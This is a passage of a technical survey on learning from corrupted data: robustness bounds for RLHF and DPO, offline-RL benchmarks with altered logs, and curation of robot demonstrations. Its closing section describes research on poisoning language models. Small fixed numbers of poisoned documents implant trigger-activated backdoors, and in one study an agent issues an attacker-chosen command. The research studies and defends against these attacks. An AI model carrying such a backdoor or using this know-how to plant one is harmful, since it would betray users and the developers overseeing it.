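Adversarial corruption sets a lower bound on a learner's error. If an adversary controls a share ε of the labels for one pair of outputs, it can make the choices look evenly split whenever the true gap between the outputs is at most log(1/(1 − 2ε)), and no learner can then tell which output is better. This threshold is 0.11 at ε = 5% and 0.51 at ε = 20%.

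Large reward gaps are harder to measure than small ones. With a gap of 5, people choose the better output 99.3% of the time. If 5% of the labels are false and all favour the other output, the share falls to 94.4%, which implies a gap of only 2.8. A small error in the choice probability produces an error in the inferred gap g that is about 2 + e^g + e^(−g) times as large. This factor is about 5 for a gap of 1 and 150 for a gap of 5. The false labels don't change the ranking of this pair, but a reward model shares features across pairs, so the distortion can spread to others. This is why nearly all the guarantees below contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards.

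The guarantees also differ in what the adversary may change and where. Under some, the adversary can change the compared outputs as well as the label. Under others, it can change any εn of the n labels, so it can concentrate them all on one rare kind of comparison. Huber label corruption is milder because every pair has the same corruption rate. Each label comes independently from the mixture (1 − ε)G + εB, where G is the clean choice distribution for that pair and B is arbitrary and may differ between pairs. Niss and Tewari similarly cap the false rewards for each action.

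### Corrupted runs and labels

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) gave the first guarantees for offline learning from corrupted comparisons. Each data point is a pair of trajectories with its label. An attacker sees the whole dataset and can rewrite any fraction ε of the points. This is strong contamination, although the paper calls it Huber's model. Like the work on logged rewards, the paper assumes a linear Markov decision process with d features and H steps.

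The algorithm first filters out runs with suspicious features, because the attacker may have altered the runs as well as the labels. It then fits the reward model by maximising a trimmed likelihood, which counts only the 1 − ε share of comparisons that the model fits best. To do this, it alternates between fitting the model and choosing which comparisons to leave out.

Trimming makes the estimate less accurate when the data are clean. If 90 of 100 people prefer one output, the correct gap is log(90/10) = 2.2. With ε set to 5%, the trimmed fit drops five of the ten dissenting labels and estimates the gap as log(90/5) = 2.9.

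Their first guarantee requires the differences between compared runs to cover every direction of the feature space. If both runs in every pair use the lift equally often, for example, the labels contain no information about its reward. Under this condition, with suitable coverage for learning the transitions as well, the suboptimality is of the order of

((H³ + √(Hd))/ξ) × ε × exp(2L + √log(1/(2δε))),

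where ξ measures coverage, L is the largest length of a run's feature vector and δ is the probability that the bound fails. Mandal and colleagues summarise the dependence as ε^(1−o(1)), meaning almost linear. At δ = 5%, reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% shrinks the bound by a factor of 6.7 instead of 10.

The factor exp(2L) matters more because L can be as large as √H, which makes exp(2L) about 560 for 10 steps and 500 million for 100. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) pointed out in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that the original bound lacked an exponential factor because of an error in the proof. The July 2026 version of the original paper includes exp(2L) in its theorem but still omits it from its summary of results.

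When the data cover only what a good policy would do, the learner has to be cautious about rewards. It keeps every reward function that explains the labels nearly as well as the best-fitting one. Among these, it looks for the one under which the best policy gains least over a reference policy. This search requires knowing how the best achievable value changes with the reward function.

The existing algorithm for logged rewards returns only values, not slopes, and its values have an error f of order √ε. Mandal and colleagues therefore estimate the slope by comparing the values at two nearby reward functions, a distance m apart. The error in the values adds f/m to the error in the slope, and the distance between the reward functions adds an error of order m. Choosing m = √f balances the two and leaves an error of order √f, so the final loss is of order ε^(1/4). The search also needs on the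 order of H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ runs of the underlying algorithm, which is about 3 trillion for H = d = 10 and ε = 1%, ignoring constant factors.

The last algorithm returns the average features of a good policy along with its value. Those averages are the slope, so there is no need to estimate it by comparing nearby values, and the loss improves to order √ε. This result requires an additional coverage condition on the average features of the comparison policy.

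### Corrupted labels only

Zhou, Wu and Orabona study a single decision, such as a choice between two answers to a prompt. Their adversary sees the data and can change a share ε of the labels, but not the answers. They assume rewards are linear in known features, so the probability of each label depends only on the difference between the two answers' features, as in ordinary logistic regression. Both RLHF and DPO therefore reduce to estimating one list of weights.

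For RLHF, the loss is of order √ε when the data cover the comparison policy and of order ε/ξ when they cover every direction. Both bounds also include an exponential factor. The √ε rate is better than Mandal and colleagues' ε^(1/4) under comparable coverage, but the problem is easier because the answers themselves are clean.

For DPO, the loss is also of order √ε, but the data have to cover every candidate policy. RLHF can penalise answers about which the comparisons provide little information. Standard DPO has no such penalty, so the fitted policy may favour answers that rarely appear in the data.

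In *Square χPO*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) removed both the linear assumption and DPO's need for wide coverage. They built on χPO, a 2024 variant of DPO that replaces log u with u + log u, where u = π(a)/π_ref(a). Suppose answer a's reward is 1 higher than answer b's, β is 0.1, and b keeps its reference probability. DPO then has to raise the probability of a by a factor of about 22,000, while χPO has to raise it by a factor of less than 9. χPO's policy therefore stays closer to the reference, and the data only need to cover the comparison policy.

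*Square χPO* replaces the loss used by DPO and χPO, −log p, with (1 − p)², known as the Brier score, where p is the probability that the policy implies for the recorded label. Under the log loss, a single false label can add a very large amount to the total, as in behaviour cloning. Under the square loss it can add at most 1, so a share ε of false labels can change the average by at most ε. This limits the mean squared error of the implied choice probabilities to order ε, and the policy's loss to order √ε.

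### From √ε to ε

Weng and colleagues improve the bound for the same algorithm through analysis alone, proving that its loss is of order ε. Under Huber label corruption, the observed choice probability for any pair is within ε of the clean one, so the mean squared shift is at most ε². With unlimited data, minimizing the square loss selects the candidate closest to the observed probabilities. The true model is within ε of them, so the fitted model is too, and the two models are at most 2ε apart in root-mean-square terms.

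This argument fails if the adversary can choose where to put the false labels. As with logged rewards, it could then corrupt every label for a share ε of the comparisons. The mean squared shift would be of order ε, and the √ε dependence would return. Weng and colleagues leave open what is possible against adaptive adversaries when the candidate policies are nonlinear.

The even spread of the corruption also matters when ε is unknown. Zhang and colleagues' theorem on unknown corruption in logged rewards depends on an adversary who can concentrate the corruption on a rare action. *Square χPO* doesn't take ε as an input, and Weng and colleagues describe it as adaptive to the corruption level. But their theorem guarantees only that a suitable β exists, so a user would still have to find it.

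Weng and colleagues show that the rate is the best possible up to a factor that depends on coverage. That factor includes e^(2R), where R is the largest reward. This term is about 7 when R = 1 and 22,000 when R = 5. When R = 5, even with ideal coverage and constants set to 1, the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.02%.

They name the log loss under Huber corruption as an open problem because that loss is unbounded. With unlimited data, however, a short calculation (not a published theorem) gives a linear rate here too. The average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observed probabilities and the true model is at most ε²(2 + e^R + e^(−R)). The fitted model's divergence can't be larger, so its root-mean-square error is at most

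ε × (1 + √((2 + e^R + e^(−R))/2)).

For R = 5 this is 9.7ε, compared with 2ε for the square loss. The square loss therefore improves the constant but not the power of ε. The remaining difficulty is to prove a comparable result for finite samples.

### Corruption before or after privacy noise

Some systems flip preference labels on purpose to protect people's privacy. Each person's device reports the true choice with probability 1 − q and the opposite otherwise, so nobody can be sure what any one person chose. To correct for the flips, the learner takes the share of reports favoring each option and multiplies its deviation from 1/2 by 1/(1 − 2q).

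When a device randomly flips each preference label with probability q for privacy, and the learner corrects for the flips, corruption does more harm if it happens after the flipping. If someone gives the device false labels, the flips shrink the shift they cause by a factor of 1 − 2q, and the correction restores it to its original size. If someone tampers with the stored labels instead, the correction magnifies the shift by 1/(1 − 2q), even though the flips never shrank it. At q = 40%, this factor is 5, so 2% of false labels do as much harm as 10% would without privacy noise.

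Weng and colleagues obtain loss terms of order ε in the first case and ε/(1 − 2q) in the second. Existing lower bounds show that this difference is unavoidable. Running the algorithm requires knowing q but not which order applies.

### Several agents and new comparisons

In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each record is a pair of trajectories with one label per agent, and the adversary may rewrite a share ε of the records. One corrupted record can therefore mislead the learner about every agent's rewards. The measure of failure is the Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its policy while the others kept theirs.

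If the data cover every direction, the gap is of order ε^(1−o(1)), again with an exponential factor, this time in H. If they cover only an equilibrium and each agent's deviations from it, the gap is of order √ε. In the second case, the method avoids Mandal and colleagues' ε^(1/4) by using the average feature difference between the two policies that produced the data in place of the slope. Both algorithms are too slow to run in general. A faster one achieves a gap of order √ε for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate and none gains by opting out in advance. Whether √ε is necessary under the weaker coverage remains open, as it does for logged rewards.

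In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study a learner that collects one new comparison per run while an adversary flips at most C labels in total. They judge a policy by its average result in the worst fraction w of outcomes. Corruption adds a total loss of order dC/w, while the loss from learning on clean data grows with 1/√w. Judging a policy by its worst 5% of outcomes, rather than by all of them, therefore multiplies the loss from corruption by 20 and the loss from learning on clean data by about 4.5.

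The table lists the offline results. Each also has a factor that grows with the range of rewards or the length of runs, plus a term for sampling error.

| Result | What the adversary can change | Coverage | Order in ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandal and colleagues, first | Any share ε of pairs with labels | Every direction | ε^(1−o(1)) |
| The same, second | As above | Comparison policy | ε^(1/4) |
| The same, third | As above | Comparison policy, with an extra condition | √ε |
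| Zhou, Wu and Orabona, RLHF | Any share ε of labels | Comparison policy | √ε |
| The same | As above | Every direction | ε |
| The same, DPO | As above | Every candidate policy | √ε |
| *Square χPO*, original analysis | Each label with probability ε | Comparison policy | √ε |
| Weng and colleagues, same algorithm | As above | Comparison policy | ε |
| Multi-agent, first | Any share ε of pairs with all labels | Every direction | ε^(1−o(1)) |
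| Multi-agent, second | As above | Equilibrium and single deviations | √ε |

### Is a minority preference an error?

The contamination model treats every label as either clean or corrupted, so it has no separate category for labels from people who sincerely and consistently disagree. Suppose 60% of the staff in the building always want the robot to take a quiet route and 40% always want it to take a fast one. A Bradley-Terry model fits the pooled labels perfectly, with a reward gap of 0.41 and ε = 0, but it treats the staff as one person who wavers. If the majority's view is taken as the clean source instead, 40% of the labels are contamination. The robot takes the quiet route in both cases.

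*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, which is disagreement caused by lapses or unclear instructions, from signal, which is disagreement that reflects people's beliefs and experience. There is evidence of both. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces disagreements in two datasets to causes such as the length and format of answers, personal taste, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) finds that experts rating the safety of mental-health answers disagree because they apply different frameworks. It also cites an earlier dataset in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety.

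Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people per prompt. For 79% of the prompts, two or more answers were each accepted by at least two of the three people. For instance, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when the present federation formed, are defensible answers to when Malaysia became independent. But the 79% is weak evidence for coherent points of view, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting that share at random would have produced a figure of about 80%. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. The Bradley-Terry model can also represent two equally acceptable answers by giving them equal rewards.

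People also rate similar items inconsistently. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines cases where one person rated two very similar items on a 100-point scale. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in one dataset and 35.7% in another. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The second figure includes prompts that differed in how harmful they were. For prompts that meant the same thing, 29% of the rating pairs differed by more than 15 points. These figures don't directly give the share of comparisons that would change, because someone who becomes stricter about both answers may still prefer the same one.

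Ghafouri and colleagues argue that this inconsistency isn't symmetric noise. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Part of this pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also consider the objection that statistical models with separate parameters for each annotator could account for such patterns. They reply that a person with no opinion, a person swayed by wording and a person with a settled minority view should be treated differently, not just assigned different amounts of noise.

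### Reading ε as distance from the model

A defender of the contamination model can reply that ε need not represent error. Under Huber label corruption, the guarantees hold for any choice probabilities between (1 − ε)p and (1 − ε)p + ε, where p is the Bradley-Terry probability. The proof does not depend on whether the choice probabilities differ from p because of malice, carelessness or sincere disagreement.

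*RoDiF* (2026) defines corrupted labels as inconsistencies that a single Bradley-Terry model can't account for. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) limits the total deviation in preference probabilities. Another approach trains a policy for the worst case among all preference distributions within a set distance of the data, sometimes measured by total variation. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that standard versions of this approach tend to be too conservative.

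The reply is mathematically correct, but the required ε can be large even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose three equal groups of people honestly and consistently rank three routes as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. In any Bradley-Terry model, at least one of these three preferences has a probability of at most one half. Raising that probability from one half to two thirds requires ε = 1/3.

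The theorems also assume that the labels are independent draws. If the same few people label hundreds of comparisons each, their shared leanings don't average out.

*Square χPO* has an extension that needs no reward function, so it allows such cycles. The extension looks for a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest rival. In this example, that policy would choose each route a third of the time. Under Huber label corruption, the extension's guarantee is again of order √ε, but it requires a stricter coverage condition. For the staff who disagree about the quiet and the fast route, the policy still takes the quiet route every time.

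## Neural-network benchmarks and human demonstrations

The bounds so far cover the worst corruption an adversary could choose. Experiments on neural networks measure how milder corruption affects the methods people use in practice, and studies of recorded demonstrations identify flaws in real data.

### Corrupting 30% of a log

Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, set up a test that later papers reuse. They altered 30% of the transitions in standard logs for three simulated robots (HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper). Each experiment altered one element of a transition: the state, the action, the reward or the next state. They trained each algorithm on the altered log and scored it in the clean environment on a scale from 0 (random actions) to 100 (an expert).

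The random version of the test added noise of up to one standard deviation to every coordinate of a state or action, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30. The adversarial version replaced a state or action with whichever value in the same one-standard-deviation range was rated worst by an agent trained on the clean log, and reversed the sign of rewards.

The table gives average scores over the three robots. EDAC and CQL are offline methods that lower their estimates for actions the log doesn't contain. IQL (implicit Q-learning) is closer to cloning, and RIQL is Yang and colleagues' robust version of it.

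| Method | State | Action | Reward | Next state | All random tests | Drop from clean | All adversarial tests | Drop from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22 | 26 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 0.4% | 21 | 13% |
| EDAC | 1 | 77 | 15 | 1 | 24 | 69% | 22 | 71% |
| CQL | 24 | 51 | 58 | 10 | 36 | 42% | 27 | 67% |
| IQL | 34 | 63 | 59 | 19 | 44 | 31% | 33 | 46% |
| RIQL | 39 | 73 | 71 | 58 | 60 | 17% | 56 | 22% |

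Random corruption barely lowered cloning's scores, partly because half of these tests corrupted rewards or next states, which cloning doesn't use. Random noise on the actions also averages out when a policy learns from squared error. Adversarial noise on the actions does not average out, and it cut cloning's average score from 24 to 12.

IQL estimates values using only logged actions. It then clones those actions, giving each a weight that grows exponentially with how far its estimated value exceeds the state's. A false value estimate can therefore give a logged action too much weight, but it doesn't directly reward the policy for choosing actions absent from the log. When Yang and colleagues replaced the weighted cloning with a policy that maximised the estimated value, the score fell almost to zero.

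IQL's main weakness is that a false next state can make its estimate of future reward wildly wrong. RIQL fits its values with Huber's 1964 penalty, so extreme targets have less influence. It also rescales the states and trains several value networks, using a low quantile of their estimates to penalise records on which they disagree. In a test that corrupted all four elements, removing any of these components lowered the score, and removing Huber's penalty lowered it most.

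Yang and colleagues also prove that corruption worsens IQL's performance by at most the order of √(ζ/N), where ζ is the total corruption over N transitions. They note that this bound goes to zero if ζ grows more slowly than N. In their test, however, 30% of every log is corrupted, so ζ grows in proportion to N and the bound does not shrink to zero as data is added. The proof also assumes that IQL has learned the right value function, but false next states interfere with learning it.

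### Later methods on the same test

RIQL's advantage depends on having plenty of data. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same 30% corruption to much smaller logs, some with only 1% of the original runs. Under random corruption, RIQL averaged 29, slightly below plain cloning at 31, while the Decision Transformer averaged 45 with no special protection. The Decision Transformer predicts the next action from the run's recent history and the reward still to be earned, so it doesn't have to rely on a single, possibly corrupted state.

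Xu and colleagues raised that average to 58 with three additions. Their version randomly blanks out parts of the network's internal representation during training, gives less weight to actions and rewards it predicts badly, and replaces the most suspicious ones with its own predictions. The weighting seemed to help most. Under adversarial corruption, their version averaged 54, compared with 42 for the unmodified Decision Transformer.

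Performance falls much further when several elements are corrupted at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced TRACER in *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions*. TRACER estimates a distribution of future rewards for each record and gives less weight to records whose distribution is widely spread. With one element corrupted, TRACER and RIQL both averaged between 56 and 61. With all four corrupted at a rate of 30%, TRACER averaged 25 and RIQL 20. If the four sets of altered transitions are independent, as in the original mixed test, 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of transitions contain at least one false element, so ε counted by transition is 76% rather than 30%.

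In *ADG*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a perfect detector by removing exactly the records they had corrupted, but the algorithms still didn't fully recover, particularly on small logs. Methods that read whole sequences failed because of the gaps this left. ADG instead uses one diffusion model to find suspicious records and another to repair them from the steps before and after. With random corruption of the states, this raised IQL's average score from 25 to 37 and the Decision Transformer's from 45 to 58.

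Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, changed how the value network trains, without changing the data, so that it reaches weights where small changes barely affect the loss. IQL improved in all twelve of their settings, and its average score rose from 34 to 44 under random corruption and from 22 to 36 under adversarial corruption. RIQL got worse in four of the twelve settings, although they describe the gains as consistent. Each result comes from only three training runs.

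Other papers change the set-up. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) covers learners that start from a corrupted log and then collect new data, which may also be corrupt. *Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20% to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method did best at every rate on a cube task, but on a maze task it overtook an older method, ReBRAC, only at 40%. If the robot carries out the random actions, this is executed corruption, and the log is accurate.

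### What a benchmark score can show

Each of these tests uses one particular Q, while a worst-case bound has to hold for every Q. The loss measured in a test is therefore only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. An algorithm that loses 20% of its score under one kind of noise could lose much more under another, so a good score is no evidence that a worst-case guarantee holds.

In two tests on Walker2d, each with 30% of the actions adversarially altered, RIQL scored 66 when each action coordinate could move by one standard deviation and 8 when it could move by two.

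The "adversarial" attacks aren't the worst case even within the one-standard-deviation limit. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RIQL averaged 39 with random changes to the states and 52 with adversarial ones. When testing ADG, Liu and colleagues also found that adversarial changes to the states did less harm than random ones to IQL, RIQL and the Decision Transformer. The attack selects values that one previously trained agent would rate badly, and these aren't necessarily the values that do most harm to a different algorithm training on the log.

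A more important limitation is that the attacker chooses how to falsify a transition, but the transitions are picked at random. The unavoidable loss of order dHε for logged rewards came from an adversary who put all the false records on one rarely logged action. With random selection, about 30% of every action's records are false, however rare the action is. The benchmarks are therefore closer to Niss and Tewari's model, which caps the share of false records for each action. This helps explain why algorithms still learn something when 76% of the transitions contain an error. It also helps that most of the altered transitions keep some correct elements and that the noise is bounded.

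The scores may also overstate how well the robust methods would work in practice. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of settings for RIQL and report different choices for different robots and attacks. Someone with a single corrupted dataset wouldn't know which attack had produced it, so they couldn't choose the settings to match.

### Demonstrations of mixed skill

Real demonstrations rarely divide neatly into clean and bad. Xu, Chen and colleagues (*CuraEval*, 2026) studied recordings from robomimic, a public collection in which six operators at three skill levels controlled a robot arm. All 300 demonstrations for each task succeed, but some are slow or clumsy. Xu and colleagues trained policies on all 300, on random subsets, and on subsets chosen by various quality measures.

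The table gives success rates for one type of policy on the Square task, in which the arm must fit a square nut onto a peg. Training on all the data gave a success rate of 79.7%.

| How the demonstrations were chosen | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 62.5% | 70.7% | 76.3% |
| Shortest | 63.0% | 76.5% | 80.4% |
| Largest estimated benefit to the policy (CUPID) | 62.8% | 77.2% | 82.0% |
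| Largest contribution to variety | 41.7% | 68.5% | 77.0% |

Of the 75 demonstrations in the shortest quarter, 60 came from the higher-skill group and only three from the lower-skill group. Training on them still worked no better than training on 75 demonstrations picked at random. Adding the other 225, which included nearly all of the less skilled work, raised the success rate by about 17 points, so if the less skilled demonstrations count as contamination, the contamination helped.

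This is consistent with Li and colleagues' error floor for cloning mixed runs, which is ε times the reward gap. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gap here is zero, so the floor is zero for any ε. If the reward also penalised slowness, the same recordings would count as worse, so whether a demonstration is bad depends partly on what the policy is meant to achieve.

Selecting demonstrations for variety did so badly partly because unusual movements often come from less skilled operators, who supplied 51 of the 75 demonstrations selected. Skill doesn't explain everything, though, because two other selections matched each other in the number of demonstrations from each skill group, yet one led to a success rate of 47% and the other to 58%.

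No selection beat the full dataset by a statistically significant margin. The best result on Square was 82.4%, and the 95% confidence interval for its advantage ran from −0.9 to 6.4 points, so a useful gain remains possible. The results also depend heavily on the evaluation procedure. With the same three training seeds, keeping the shortest 75% of demonstrations appeared to raise success from 76.7% to 86.7% under Xu and colleagues' original procedure, but to lower it from 80.5% to 79.5% after they changed which checkpoints they reported, the number of trials and the evaluation seed.

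That is a reason for caution about more favourable results. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) reports that a general-purpose robot policy learned to open a microwave better after 40% of each participant's demonstrations were removed. Each policy had 20 trials, so at a true success rate of 50% the standard error of the measured rate is about 11 percentage points. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how much each recorded action helps the policy on held-out examples, and reports success rates on a real robot up to 30% higher than with other ways of choosing data. This doesn't show how much better the policy is than one trained on all the data. The method also removes failed demonstrations, and robomimic's 300 demonstrations include none.

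### More than one good source

People often do the same task in different ways. The contamination model allows for this because its single clean distribution P can be a mixture of several operators and strategies, but a learner that recovers P perfectly will also reproduce that mixture.

Suppose half the operators push a heavy door near its edge and half push it near the hinge. Both methods always work for people, but the cloned robot is less precise and gets through 95% of the time when it pushes near the edge and 55% when it pushes near the hinge. The data contains no bad runs, so ε is 0, yet the robot succeeds only 75% of the time overall. Removing the hinge demonstrations would raise that to 95%.

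Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, train a first policy on all the demonstrations, let it attempt the task, and train a classifier to tell its successful attempts from its failures. They then filter the original demonstrations with the classifier. Policies trained on the filtered set succeeded 15 to 35 percentage points more often than policies trained on all the data. Chen and colleagues note that even people can find unreliable strategies in the demonstrations hard to spot.

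The gains are much larger than any in *CuraEval*, which tested neither this method nor these datasets. The method needs new trials, so it isn't purely offline. It also scores a demonstration by what happens when a particular policy imitates it, and those scores may not hold for another policy. CUPID also uses a policy's own trials, and when Xu and colleagues ran it with three separately trained policies, the rankings had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.31. In the contamination model, by contrast, whether a record is good or bad doesn't depend on which policy learns from it.

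### Faults that depend on the situation

Operators make more mistakes in difficult situations, so the share of bad runs can understate the ε that Huber's version of the model requires. Suppose 10% of deliveries involve a heavy door, operators fumble half of those, and every other delivery is perfect. Then only 5% of runs are bad. But a Huber mixture with ε = 5% would keep at least 95% of the good heavy-door runs, and this dataset is missing half of them, so describing it as a Huber mixture requires ε = 50%.

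*Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared two kinds of fault in a simple simulated pick-and-place task, with defects in 40% of the demonstrations. The milder faults included shaky movements and recordings that stopped early. The more serious fault was always that the gripper opened while carrying the object and dropped it. Every policy trained on 150 demonstrations, to separate the effect of data quality from that of quantity.

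| Training data | Mild faults | Dropped object |
|---|---|---|
| Only clean demonstrations | 72.0% | 62.7% |
| Contaminated data, unfiltered | 55.3% | 36.0% |
| Filtered by unusual actions (isolation forest) | 71.3% | 35.3% |
| Filtered by smoothness | 70.0% | 27.3% |

Bedi chose the dropped-object fault because it would be hard to see in the actions alone, and measures based only on actions couldn't detect it. A method that also compared the path of each demonstration with its nearest neighbours raised the success rate to 48.0%, recovering less than half of the loss. Another path-based method detected the fault fairly well but hardly improved the policy, with a success rate of 37.3%. Each method had three training runs, and results for mild faults varied by up to 20 points between runs.

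The unfiltered result is close to what Li and colleagues' formula predicts. If clean data gives 62.7% and a policy copying the bad runs always fails, cloning the mixture should succeed 0.6 × 62.7% = 37.6% of the time, and the measured rate was 36.0%. A fault at one moment in a run therefore did about as much harm as the theory allows for when whole runs are bad. It mainly made the filters fail, because they rely on bad demonstrations looking unusual.

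### Are the bounds too pessimistic?

Bounds for strong contamination still hold when faults depend on the situation. The attacker in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, could choose to alter only records from difficult situations. At ε = 5%, strong contamination covers the heavy-door example, apart from small chance variations in the number of bad runs. A critic can still object that such a bound is too pessimistic.

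The complaint that the bounds are too pessimistic is partly justified for logged rewards. RIQL kept about 80% of its clean score with 30% of the transitions altered, in runs of up to 1,000 steps. For runs of that length, with all constants set to 1, Zhang and colleagues' full-coverage bound is uninformative once one transition in a million is bad, even with a single feature. This is only a rough comparison, because the robot tasks don't satisfy the theorem's linear assumptions. Loose proofs explain only part of the gap. Under the same rough assumptions, the unavoidable loss dHε reaches the largest possible reward at ε = 30% with four features. A better proof can't remove that loss, so a more optimistic guarantee has to restrict the adversary.

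The theory is much less pessimistic about cloning whole runs, as the dropped-object test and the heavy-door example suggest. If a clone copies the fumbles half the time at heavy doors, it loses 5% of all deliveries, which is exactly Rε when R is the reward for a delivery.

A cap on the share of bad records in each situation would justify more optimistic bounds for logged rewards. The benchmarks satisfy such a cap by construction, but human data would have to be checked for it, and an overall error rate isn't enough to do that. In the heavy-door example, an inspector who looked at 100 random runs would find about five bad ones and might conclude that the data were fine, whereas one who looked at 20 heavy-door runs would find about ten bad ones.

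The strong contamination model is less useful when demonstrators vary in skill. If every slightly imperfect recording counts as corrupted, the bounds hold but are too loose to be informative. Measures of the size of corruption, such as Ye and colleagues' ζ, suit this case better, but they don't account for robomimic's less skilled demonstrations, which improved the policy.

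## Poisoning that depends on the number of bad examples

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. Recent experiments suggest that the number of bad examples needed to implant one hardly depends on the amount of clean data. The bounds so far depend instead on ε, the share of bad data, and the guaranteed loss falls as ε falls. If an attacker can add only a fixed number of bad records, ε shrinks as the clean dataset grows, which suggests that the danger shrinks too, but backdoors are an exception.

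### The same number at every dataset size

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The study mainly concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses public web text that outsiders can influence.

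They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

Souly and colleagues mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. These taught the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. They ran the training three times for each combination, producing 72 models in all. They measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of the model's text. A rise of 50 already means noticeably garbled text. With 250 documents the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were too few.

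The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Counted by token, ε was 0.0035% for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the attack's success had depended on this share, poisoning the largest model would have required more than 5,000 documents.

The pattern also held when Souly and colleagues resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to implant a different behaviour, switching from English to German. In fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows pretraining, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed between 50 and 90 bad examples to switch languages more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only about five more bad examples, though they caution that other formulas would fit about as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each training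 step moves the model, had a much larger effect than dataset size, and the number of bad examples needed varied from 20 to 90 over the range of learning rates they tried.

Souly and colleagues name two main limits of their study. They tested only a narrow set of behaviours, and more complex ones may need more data. They also did not establish whether the backdoors would survive the realistic training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a small test, further training on German questions with English answers nearly removed the language switch from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. But those examples opposed the implanted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor may not have any like them.

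### Follow-up studies in 2026

Anthropic likewise says the finding is about simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could implant a complex behaviour in a leading model, because producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data and the largest model tested was far smaller than the leading ones.

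Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied a harder behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters to carry out tasks by issuing computer commands, and poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text so that a trigger would make the finished agent issue a command of the attacker's choice. The backdoor survived later training, all of which used clean data. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's request, the largest agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. When the trigger was a rare string inside unrelated material, the largest agent reached only 10.5%.

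Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison for the rare string. With 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, again counting any success in 32 attempts. This result comes from a single training run. The backdoor was far weaker than the one Souly and colleagues produced with a tenth as many documents. The behaviour was harder, and Hu and colleagues measured it after several further stages of clean training, so the comparison doesn't show how much each difference contributed. The effect of the number of bad documents also can't be separated from the effect of their share in Hu and colleagues' study, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens.

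*SilentCall* (2026) does separate the number of bad examples from their share of the data, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 bad examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. No run with fewer than 750 bad examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when nearly half the data was bad. With about 1,000 or more bad examples, success was common. The share of bad data was not consistently related to success. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test than Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, where it varied a hundredfold. Clean data also helped the attacker, because it taught the model to behave normally without the trigger. When bad examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor was no longer hidden.

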